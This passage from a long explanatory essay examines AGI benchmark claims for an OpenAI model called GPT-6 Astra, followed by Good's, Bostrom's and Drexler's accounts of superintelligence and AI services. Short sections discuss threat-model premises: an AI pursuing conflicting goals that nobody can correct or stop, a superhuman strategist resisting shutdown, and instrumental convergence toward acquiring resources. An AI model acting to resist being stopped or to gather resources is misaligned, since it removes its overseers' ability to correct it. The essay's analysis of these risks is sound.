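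The 99.9% score with the adapter is the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use. The Next Web argues that an "assembled system" earned that score, while OpenAI sells a model, but this somewhat understates the result. Any customer's software can use the features the adapter relies on, and OpenAI's own products work the same way. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games and only preserves what Astra has already worked out. People taking the test could also remember their earlier thoughts.

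The Standard score is also a reasonable test of whether a system knows what it will need to remember. In that harness, the model decides what to write down for later, and Astra evidently left out things it needed. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, although a person who forgot every thought between moves would probably do badly too.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code as well as preserve memory. While playing tu93, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The people who took the tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so the ability to write them is the model's own.

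With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web. If Nvidia's engineers put strategies for these games into the harness, the result partly reflects their skill, by Chollet's reasoning. It mostly reflects the model's own ability if the harness only gave it somewhere to keep its work.

### What the games measure about efficiency

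With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It learns these games from less experience of them than people need. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

This is only part of Chollet's *E*, however, because the score counts what a player does during the game but not what the player learned beforehand. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train Astra. A human player brings years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution, which are also hard to count. So the test shows that Astra is efficient within a game, but not that it has learned more efficiently than people overall.

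It's also unclear how much Astra had practised on similar games. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this covers the software around the model, not its training. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of generated games, quick learning in a new one would be less impressive.

People are also much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The least expensive Provider Adapter run cost $17,332, enough to pay for more than 1,300 attempts by people. Efficiency therefore has to be judged separately for each resource, since Astra uses fewer actions but costs more money.

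### Uneven results outside the games

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The score is the share of problems with the right final answer. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks by operating a computer.

Astra's OSWorld score of 72.6% gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share of tasks it completed is at most 72.6% and could be much lower. Astra could have got the same score by doing 72.6% of the work on every task and finishing none of them. An employer who needs a completed tax form cares about the share of tasks completed.

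OpenAI's computer-security results show why it matters whether a test is new. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for the public, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen those flaws, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

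Part of the drop may come from familiarity with the older flaws, as Chollet would expect, but the newer ones might also be harder. The results don't suggest that Astra's improvement was only memorisation, since it gained more over Sol on the recent flaws (33.5 points, or 27.5 using the 11.5% score for Sol that OpenAI substituted after launch) than on the older ones (21.5 points).

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, a much broader measure. Astra scored 61 on the version in use at launch, the same as Sol, the model it replaced, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. Astra improved at long professional tasks but got worse at others, including banking support and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index the day after launch, so this comparison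 applies only to the older set of tests.

Later models still have uneven results. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. That month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, which tests work with real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an example in which the model must find how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

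This score is strict because it requires five successes. If every question were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, 62.5% would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt. But a model probably gets some questions right every time and others only occasionally. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought the new Astra was more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but people do use models for things that benchmarks don't measure.

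Showing that a model is jagged requires comparing it with people, so none of these percentages is enough alone. A score of 39% on recent software flaws might be far better than most security professionals could manage, and the meaning of 97.6% on FrontierMath depends on how hard the problems are for people. ARC Prize tested people on its games, but most of the results above have no such comparison.

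### Has AGI arrived?

Some researchers thought AGI already existed before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the language models of the time qualified. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, which doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or resemblance to a human mind. Their strongest point is that no person is perfect or has mastered every subject, yet people still count as generally intelligent.

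Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than the company's benchmark claims when it launched Astra. "I think we're there," he told reporters (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026), though he left readers to decide. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, repeats a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Fortune (2026), he had expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thinks it has come in pieces. Gradual arrival fits the view that generality comes in degrees, and makes an exact arrival date hard to defend.

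Brockman's claim also depends on which of OpenAI's definitions he means. The company's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fortune cites an older definition that covers *all* such work, while The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A system could meet The Next Web's version and still be unable to do many paid jobs.

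ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it released ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra would pass a better test.

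In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualifies as AGI. In 2022, he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. His proposed tests included understanding a film, working as a competent cook, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. He has long objected that language models make serious errors in unfamiliar situations, even when they do very well in familiar ones.

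Astra's reliability is hard to judge because its results vary widely between tests. OpenAI reported that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it presents false claims as fact, was 4.2% on an internal test. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, the rate was 51%, down from 92%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found barely any details of OpenAI's test in the documentation, according to The Next Web, so outsiders can't tell why the rates differ so much.

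### Which disagreements are about facts

Even if everyone accepted all of Astra's scores and knew exactly how OpenAI had trained it, Chen's and Chollet's supporters could still disagree about whether it is general. A system that needed a million examples to learn what a person learns from ten could have all the breadth and depth that Chen and colleagues require, but it wouldn't meet ARC Prize's definition. More testing can't settle whether AGI should mean having abilities or acquiring them efficiently.

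The same is true of the two harness scores, since people can agree on how each harness works and still disagree about whether "Astra" means the model or the product. Marcus's objection is also partly about definition, because someone has to decide how reliable an AGI should be. People make mistakes too, and Chen and colleagues don't count those mistakes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

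*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes an earlier dispute, from 2023, when researchers claimed to have found "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Their critics largely agreed about what the model could do, but denied that this counted as general intelligence. The article also applied several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, human cognitive abilities or efficient learning, and it couldn't be judged under economic definitions because there wasn't enough evidence that AI could replace workers.

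But that analysis used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. Astra's 95.0% on the same benchmark and its results on the games weaken the case against calling it general under the efficient-learning definitions. New evidence can therefore change whether a model counts as general under a given definition, but it can't determine which definition people should use.

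Several disagreements about Astra are factual in this way. OpenAI's data would show how much of its training resembled the ARC games. Testers could measure whether Astra makes serious mistakes in unfamiliar work more often than a competent person by giving both the same tasks under the same conditions. ARC Prize's definition also has testable implications well beyond games. Testers could pick skills that neither Astra nor a group of people had practised, such as using an unfamiliar scientific instrument or running a small organisation, and compare how much instruction and practice each needed to become competent. Learning over several weeks would also test long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked according to the AGI Score. If Astra kept pace with people across a wide range of such skills, ARC Prize would have the evidence that Knoop thought was missing in September.

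## Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and what it leaves open

The idea of a machine that outthinks every human is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good as saying that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless begins his paper by claiming that human survival depends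 on building such a machine early.

Good's definition is not enough to support his argument, because he compares the machine with individuals, and a team would probably build it. A machine that designs better than any single engineer might still design worse than the thousands of engineers who made it. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference, if there are enough computers.

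The definition also doesn't determine how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose every machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself on some scale. After 50 generations, the newest machine is about 117 times as good as the first. But if each improvement is half the size of the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never reaches 22%. An explosion follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

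### The 1998 definition, clause by clause

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He names three of the fields: social skills, creativity in science, and general wisdom.

"Much smarter" requires a large margin but gives no unit for measuring it. "The best human brains" is a higher standard than the median adult, but it could mean either the best all-rounder or the best person in each field. Suppose three people have these scores for physics, fiction and negotiation: a physicist (95, 40, 30), a novelist (30, 95, 50) and a diplomat (40, 50, 95). A machine that scores (97, 60, 60) has a higher average than any of them, so it beats the best all-rounder, but it beats the best person in each field only in physics.

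The second reading fits the phrase "in practically every field" better. It is also more useful because a society can give each job to the person who does it best, so a machine has to beat all of those specialists before people have nothing left to contribute.

"Practically every" allows some exceptions, but presumably not in the three fields the definition names. Requiring scientific creativity excludes a system that knows everything already published but never adds to it, and requiring social skills excludes one that is brilliant at mathematics but easy to manipulate.

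The "general wisdom" requirement is harder to interpret, and Bostrom later dropped it. In his 2014 book, he describes wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He then imagines a very large, well-coordinated organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects the risk of destroying itself. It grows explosively for a short time and then collapses. Under the book's definition, the organisation would still be a superintelligence if it were capable enough, whereas the 1998 definition excludes it for lack of wisdom. Dropping the requirement makes the term more useful for thinking about danger, because an extremely capable system with poor judgement is one of the dangers people worry about.

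### Implementation, consciousness and companies

Bostrom says his 1998 definition leaves open how a superintelligence works. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cortical tissue grown in a laboratory. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) adds a human brain with extra circuitry. So a superintelligence need not be artificial, and a person with good enough implants would qualify.

The definition also leaves open whether the system is conscious. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (1997), mentions only the implementation alongside the definition, not consciousness. In his 2014 book, Bostrom again leaves the question open. He accepts that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but the book is about what would bring about a superintelligence and what the consequences would be. Under the definition, two systems with identical abilities are therefore equally superintelligent,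 even if only one is conscious and switching it off would amount to killing someone.

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

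Bostrom's claim that companies are not intellects is hard to reconcile with his leaving open how a superintelligence is implemented. If networked computers can form an intellect, it is not obvious why networked people can't. Bostrom could say that the computers would be more tightly connected, but his definition doesn't specify how tightly connected the parts of an intellect must be.

The argument from performance is stronger. Companies greatly exceed individuals at work that divides into parts, but at best match them at tasks that people can't usefully share, such as holding a conversation or playing a fast game of chess. If a company sends its best talker to hold a conversation, it converses only as well as that person does, which is not "much smarter than the best human brains".

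### The 2014 wording and the chess program

The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, which he calls tentative, compares the system with "humans" instead of "the best human brains", and replaces "practically every field" with "virtually all domains of interest". In the next chapter, Bostrom again compares the system with the best current human minds, but it only has to outperform them across "many very general cognitive domains", which is a weaker requirement than "virtually all". Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of the book, points out that Bostrom concedes the later wording is vague.

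Bostrom doesn't count Deep Fritz, a chess program, as a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess. He does allow the word when it is restricted to a named field. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might do nothing else.

By a strict standard, chess programs aren't superintelligent even at chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online essay, describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so Black can draw just by moving the king around. A human player can see this easily, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. Stockfish is superhuman at chess as a whole, but people are still better at judging blocked positions, which could count as a domain of its own.

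### Five paths

Because the definition doesn't specify an implementation, the 2014 book can consider five quite different ways of reaching superintelligence.

On the AI path, programmers write a system that learns. Turing suggested in 1950 that they could program something like a child's mind and then educate it. Bostrom adds the idea of a "seed AI" that also improves its own design. He expects most AIs, at least at first, to be very unlike people, with different strengths and weaknesses.

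One argument that this path is feasible is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it too. Bostrom finds this inconclusive. He estimates that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10^16, and computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching even the lower figure would take about a century. A search aimed at intelligence would need much less computation than simulating evolution, but he could not say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

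Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run it. This requires very good equipment but no theory of how thinking works. A successful copy would start with the same strengths and weaknesses as the person it came from. When Bostrom wrote, nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*. In the 1980s, biologists had mapped the connections between its 302 neurons, but not how strong those connections were.

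Biological enhancement would improve human brains directly. Bostrom expects little from better nutrition or drugs in people who are already healthy, and more from selecting embryos by their genes. Embryo selection takes at least a generation, and he thinks it would produce at best fairly weak forms of superintelligence.

Bostrom is more doubtful about brain-computer interfaces. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the bottleneck is making sense of information rather than receiving it. A device that also understood the information would be an AGI, and it would not need to be implanted.

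Networks and organisations are the remaining path to superintelligence. Better communication and institutions let groups of people solve harder problems. One of Bostrom's examples is prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Bostrom thinks AI will probably reach superintelligence first, though whole brain emulation might. He also argues that having several paths should make us more confident of reaching superintelligence, since if one is blocked, the others remain. How much more confident depends on whether the paths face separate obstacles. If five independent paths each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 83%. If all five would succeed or fail together, the chance would still be 30%.

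The choice of path could also affect what happens afterwards, because an emulation of a kind person might keep that person's values, while an AI would have no human motives unless someone managed to give it some. Both could meet the definition, so someone deciding which path to fund would need to know more than whether it leads to superintelligence.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

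The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

Whether this counts as exceeding human performance depends on whether the test has a time limit. In a one-hour test, the emulation would have the equivalent of 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, and would beat nearly anyone. With no time limit, it would do only as well as the person it was copied from. In 1998, Bostrom called a sped-up human mind "weak" superintelligence and observed that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a person's.

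Speed also helps less with work that involves waiting. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of growing cells. A mind that is 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in 13 minutes, but the cells still take 10 days to grow, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The definition is relative to the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century. Bostrom suggests that humanity today could already seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when there were at least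 a thousand times fewer people.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares humans with other animals to explain this. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, but elephants and whales lack complex language and long-term planning. He also describes people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. Some talents evidently depend on specialised circuitry, so there may be talents that no human has the circuitry for.

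Someone who agrees with David Deutsch that people are universal explainers would deny that any mind could be qualitatively smarter than a person. But Bostrom claims that some problems are out of our reach "for all practical purposes", which could be true even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation by hand, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. An ordinary processor does them in a second or less. The person could also finish the calculation without understanding the answer, so a quality superintelligence might be more than just quicker.

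The three forms have no fixed ranking. A speed superintelligence is best for long chains of steps that must happen in order, and a collective superintelligence is best for work that can be divided or needs many points of view. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would be the most capable in "some vague sense", because it could solve problems the others can't. Any of the forms could eventually build the others, so the differences might not last long.

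### Does MegaEarth pass the 1998 test?

By Bostrom's 1998 reasoning, MegaEarth is not a superintelligence. It is a much larger version of the scientific community, and nobody could have a real-time conversation with either. The larger population would include some more capable individuals, but they would still be human.

The 2014 book includes MegaEarth by changing the requirements. It defines a collective superintelligence as a "system", so MegaEarth need not be shown to be an intellect, and requires it to excel in "many very general" domains, so it can still be weak in some, such as conversation. But the book's main definition still begins with "any intellect", and MegaEarth does not clearly meet it. Bostrom partly resolves this by suggesting that a collective could become so well integrated that it forms a single mind, which would be a quality superintelligence and could also satisfy the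 1998 definition.

The collective standard is stricter than the others in one respect, because it requires a system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including today's companies and research communities. A machine could be much smarter than every individual and still achieve less than the world's scientists do together.

### What a definition by performance gains

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so people can agree on whether a system qualifies without first agreeing on what intelligence is or whether machines really think. The Levels of AGI framework has the same advantage because it focuses on capabilities, not processes. Bostrom's definition also covers computers, emulations and enhanced brains, so an argument about the effects of superhuman ability can apply to all of them.

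Bostrom's definition leaves a lot open. A system could meet it whether its goal was to cure diseases or calculate digits of pi, or it had no goals at all. It might act on its own for years, or it might only answer questions. Engineers might understand every part of it or none. There might be one such system or millions, perhaps competing with each other. Drexler's proposal for AI services raises the possibility of superhuman ability without any single general agent.

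An argument that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore needs other premises. One such argument assumes that the system would pursue goals, that those goals would conflict with ours, and that nobody could correct or stop it in time. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 51%. Someone could accept that superintelligence is coming and still reject the conclusion by disputing any one of these premises. Predictions that superintelligence would cure diseases also need extra premises, such as that the system would try to find cures and that people would use them.

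Bostrom addresses some of what his definition leaves open in two separate theses. His orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, great ability doesn't guarantee good intentions. His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. The second thesis is about agents, so it doesn't apply to a system that only answers questions unless that system also has goals.

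The definition does support the premise about control. If a system much better than any human at strategy and persuasion resisted being stopped, people would struggle to stop it. But a system could be dangerous without meeting the definition. Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion begins with an AI that might be good only at programming and AI research, and worse than humans at most other things.

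### Of interest to whom, and by how much?

The phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify which domains count. A security agency might list hacking, persuasion, military planning and weapons research. An education ministry might list explaining fractions and noticing when a child is upset. If a system was far better than people at everything on the agency's list but poor at everything on the ministry's, the agency would consider it a superintelligence, while the ministry would consider it a narrow tool.

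However, the definition has to restrict which domains count. It would be odd not to call a system superintelligent just because it couldn't recognise individual pigeons by their walk. The best solution is to say what the classification is for and then list the domains that matter for that purpose.

"Greatly" is vague for a different reason, which is that few domains have a natural unit. Chess does. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

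1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess, a player with a 200-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%, so someone could define "greatly better at chess" as a lead of 400 points. Wisdom has no comparable rating. Bostrom says that "much faster" means something like multiple orders of magnitude, but otherwise trusts readers to interpret such words sensibly.

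People can also do some tasks about as well as they can be done. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly or spell common words, so no machine can greatly exceed people at either. If many domains were like this, nothing could be a superintelligence on a literal reading of the definition. One solution is to judge a domain by its hardest tasks, where there is still room for improvement. Another is to compare the system with a group instead of an individual, as Genewein and colleagues do by using tens of thousands of experts. This works well for research, where a larger group can usually do more, but not for noughts and crosses.

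### Kelly's objection and the reply from dominance

A more radical objection is that no margin would make sense, because intelligence is not a single quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Kelly thinks that minds combine many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

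*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are better at all of those skills. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't require putting different abilities on one scale. Likewise, a machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than people in a clear sense.

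The reply shows that the phrase has a meaning, which is enough to refute Kelly's conclusion as he states it, but this doesn't mean dominance will be common. Suppose two minds differ in ten independent abilities, and each mind is equally likely to be ahead in any of them. The chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. Dominance is much more likely if abilities are correlated, as benchmark scores tend to be, but Kelly is right that many pairs of minds would have no clear order.

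Kelly also doubts that any machine will ever dominate people. He argues that engineers face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Machines have outdone human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task people do.

This is a reasonable argument that general systems will lose to specialised machines, but it doesn't show that they will lose to people. Suppose a machine has 50 units of ability to divide among five domains, and a person has 4 units in each. A general machine with 10 units in each domain would lose badly to a specialist with all 50 in one, but it would still outperform the person in all five. The trade-off prevents general machines from outperforming people in every domain only if the machines have too little total ability. Software is also usually easier to combine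 than a crane and a sprinter, since several programs can run in one data centre.

Dominance is also limited as a reply because it needs a list of abilities. A commenter on the CITP post asks whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a centre fielder. We clearly don't, so people might still be ahead in an ability that nobody has thought of.

Dominance also doesn't capture "greatly", because a machine that was only 1% better than people at everything would still dominate them. Judging whether a margin is large requires some scale within each domain, but it doesn't require a common scale for comparing skill at mathematics with skill at conversation.

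Finally, most definitions of superintelligence require superiority in "virtually all" domains, which is weaker than dominance because it allows exceptions. Someone then has to decide how many exceptions to allow and whether some matter more than others. People already make such decisions, as Kelly's squirrel example shows. Humans don't dominate squirrels if remembering acorns counts, but hardly anyone hesitates to call humans more intelligent.

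### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can happen safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

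| Definition | Margin | Compared with | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Statement, 2025 | Significantly outperforms | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

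The statement is about AI that companies are trying to build, so it doesn't cover enhanced people or better institutions. It refers to tasks rather than domains, and there are more tasks than domains, so it matters more how many exceptions "essentially" allows. It also omits "of interest", so on a literal reading even useless cognitive tasks count. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

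The vagueness of Bostrom's definition causes more trouble for a prohibition on developing superintelligence than for a philosophical argument. Bostrom can discuss what a superintelligence might do without saying exactly where the category begins, but a developer needs to know which projects are illegal. A performance test also works only on a system that has already been developed. To enforce the prohibition before then, a regulator would need another sign, such as the computing power used in a training run or the abilities of the previous model, and would have to judge how well it predicts superintelligence.

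## Drexler's AI services: superhuman ability without one general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability could come from a growing collection of AI services instead of a single machine with goals of its own. People who argue about superintelligence usually imagine such a machine, although Bostrom's definition doesn't require one. A service is a task, such as translating a document, that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program.

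Drexler starts from the premise that AI will gradually automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI would automate those too, and each automated task would speed up work on the rest. Eventually, AI services would together cover nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so the services would have it collectively even if no single service did. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describe comprehensiveness as filling the role in CAIS that generality has in AGI.

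Drexler expected AI research to need human insight for some time, but he saw no task that AI would never be able to do. Someone who thinks that general intelligence has a threshold, as David Deutsch does, would reject that premise. On that view, AI could automate one routine task after another and still never be able to do the tasks that require new explanations.

### A bicycle lamp, service by service

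As an invented example, a manufacturer wants a rear bicycle lamp that brightens when a car approaches.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | The manufacturer's request | Questions about price and riders, then a specification |
| Design | The specification | Several designs for the circuit, lens and case |
| Criticism | The designs | Faults, such as a lens that dazzles drivers |
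| Optimisation | The design the manufacturer chose | A cheaper version with a longer battery life |
| Testing | Prototypes | Results for rain, vibration and night riding |
| Production planning | The tested design | Instructions for the factory's machines |
| Monitoring | Complaints and returned lamps | Faults to fix in the next version |

Each service finishes when it delivers its result, and none needs a goal beyond that. A person at the company chooses between the designs.

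Suppose no existing service can tell an approaching car from a parked one using a cheap radar sensor. A development service collects recordings, trains a small detector, tests it and adds it to the collection. The development service doesn't modify itself, because the detector is a separate program. The detector inside each lamp doesn't learn either. But if 100,000 lamps each send back an hour of recordings a day, the development service receives more than eleven years of recordings daily and can use them to send every lamp a better detector. Drexler makes the same point about self-driving cars, which improve much faster when their manufacturer pools their recordings.

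Drexler also criticises Good's and Bostrom's definitions for treating intelligence as adult competence. We call children intelligent when they learn quickly and experts intelligent when they perform well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but developers routinely separate them in software. A language model that scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, could belong to a collection of AI services that improves every week.

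### Breadth of ability and unity of agency

One way to give the collection a capability profile is to take the best score any service achieves in each domain. Ten specialists might each score 95 in a different domain and zero in the other nine. If covering a domain requires a score of at least 60, each specialist covers one domain and the collection covers all ten.

That assumes something sends each task to the right specialist, so the collection's breadth depends on coordination as well as on its parts. If 80% of tasks go to the right specialist and the rest fail, the collection scores 76 in every domain and still covers all ten. At 60%, the scores fall to 57 and it covers none.

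Unity of agency is a separate property. A system has it to the extent that one set of goals governs what all its parts do over time. A program that trades a single share around the clock to maximise profit is narrow but unified. Drexler's example of a system that is broad but not unified is a translation system. Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would improve its translations, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and stop.

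A group of rational services isn't necessarily rational as a whole. Suppose three services rank three lamp designs. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the services vote on each pair, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function gives each option a number so that the system always chooses the option with the higher number, and no numbers fit this cycle. So the group doesn't maximise any utility function, even though each service could.

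This shows that a system of agents need not behave as one agent, as Drexler claims, though it still might. The manufacturer has to pick a lamp, so somebody will break the cycle. If a program with stable preferences always makes the final choice, the system will behave much more like a single agent.

### Does the collection count as an intellect?

A complete set of services could hold a real-time conversation, unlike companies and the scientific community, which Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes. One service would coordinate the others behind what Drexler calls a "seamless interface", so talking to the set might feel like talking to one extremely capable assistant. The set could also meet Bostrom's 2014 definition of a collective superintelligence, which requires only a "system".

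Drexler treats the services as separate because clients can communicate with them separately. A manufacturer can show a design to a critic without involving the designer, or ask a competing designer for an alternative. Treating the whole collection as one entity would hide these options.

Having parts isn't enough to establish this kind of separateness. If it were, we could call each lobe of the brain a service, as Richard Ngo, who later proposed *t*-AGI, observes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Drexler's services differ from lobes in that each has a specific, known task, and we can ask one service for a second opinion on a question we sent to another.

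Whether the collection of services is "an intellect" depends on whether the word refers to what a system can do or how it is organised. Judged by performance, the collection could be a superintelligence. Its organisation matters more to someone deciding how to control it, because a client can consult, replace or switch off one service, but might not have those options with a single agent.

### Would one general system do better?

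Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

His example is the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. The lamp could pose a similar problem if a lens that doesn't dazzle drivers needs a larger battery, which changes the case and the price. A designer who understands the whole lamp will notice this immediately, while separate services may have to pass the design back and forth.

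Ngo has no objection to modules themselves, but he thinks that requiring people to understand each module's job is a handicap, because training a whole system together often produces a better division of labour than people can design. Drexler accepts such training within a service, but thinks the best way to build broad abilities will be to combine focused ones, as developers do with vision and planning in a self-driving car.

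Ngo's argument from shared abilities is stronger. Many services would need the same language skills, planning and general knowledge, so building these once could be more efficient. For example, if Drexler's translation system has learned enough chemistry and engineering to translate anything, it already has much of what it needs to answer questions about those subjects. A system that also learned new tasks as quickly as people do wouldn't need retraining for each one, and Ngo thinks it would be an ordinary AGI.

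Part of Drexler's reply is true by definition. He says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. Since the services could include building general agents, it is hard to see how they could fall short. The debatable claim is that *bounded* services can do everything a general agent can, about as well and as cheaply. Ngo's examples concern that claim and can't be answered by definition.

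### Would competition favour agents?

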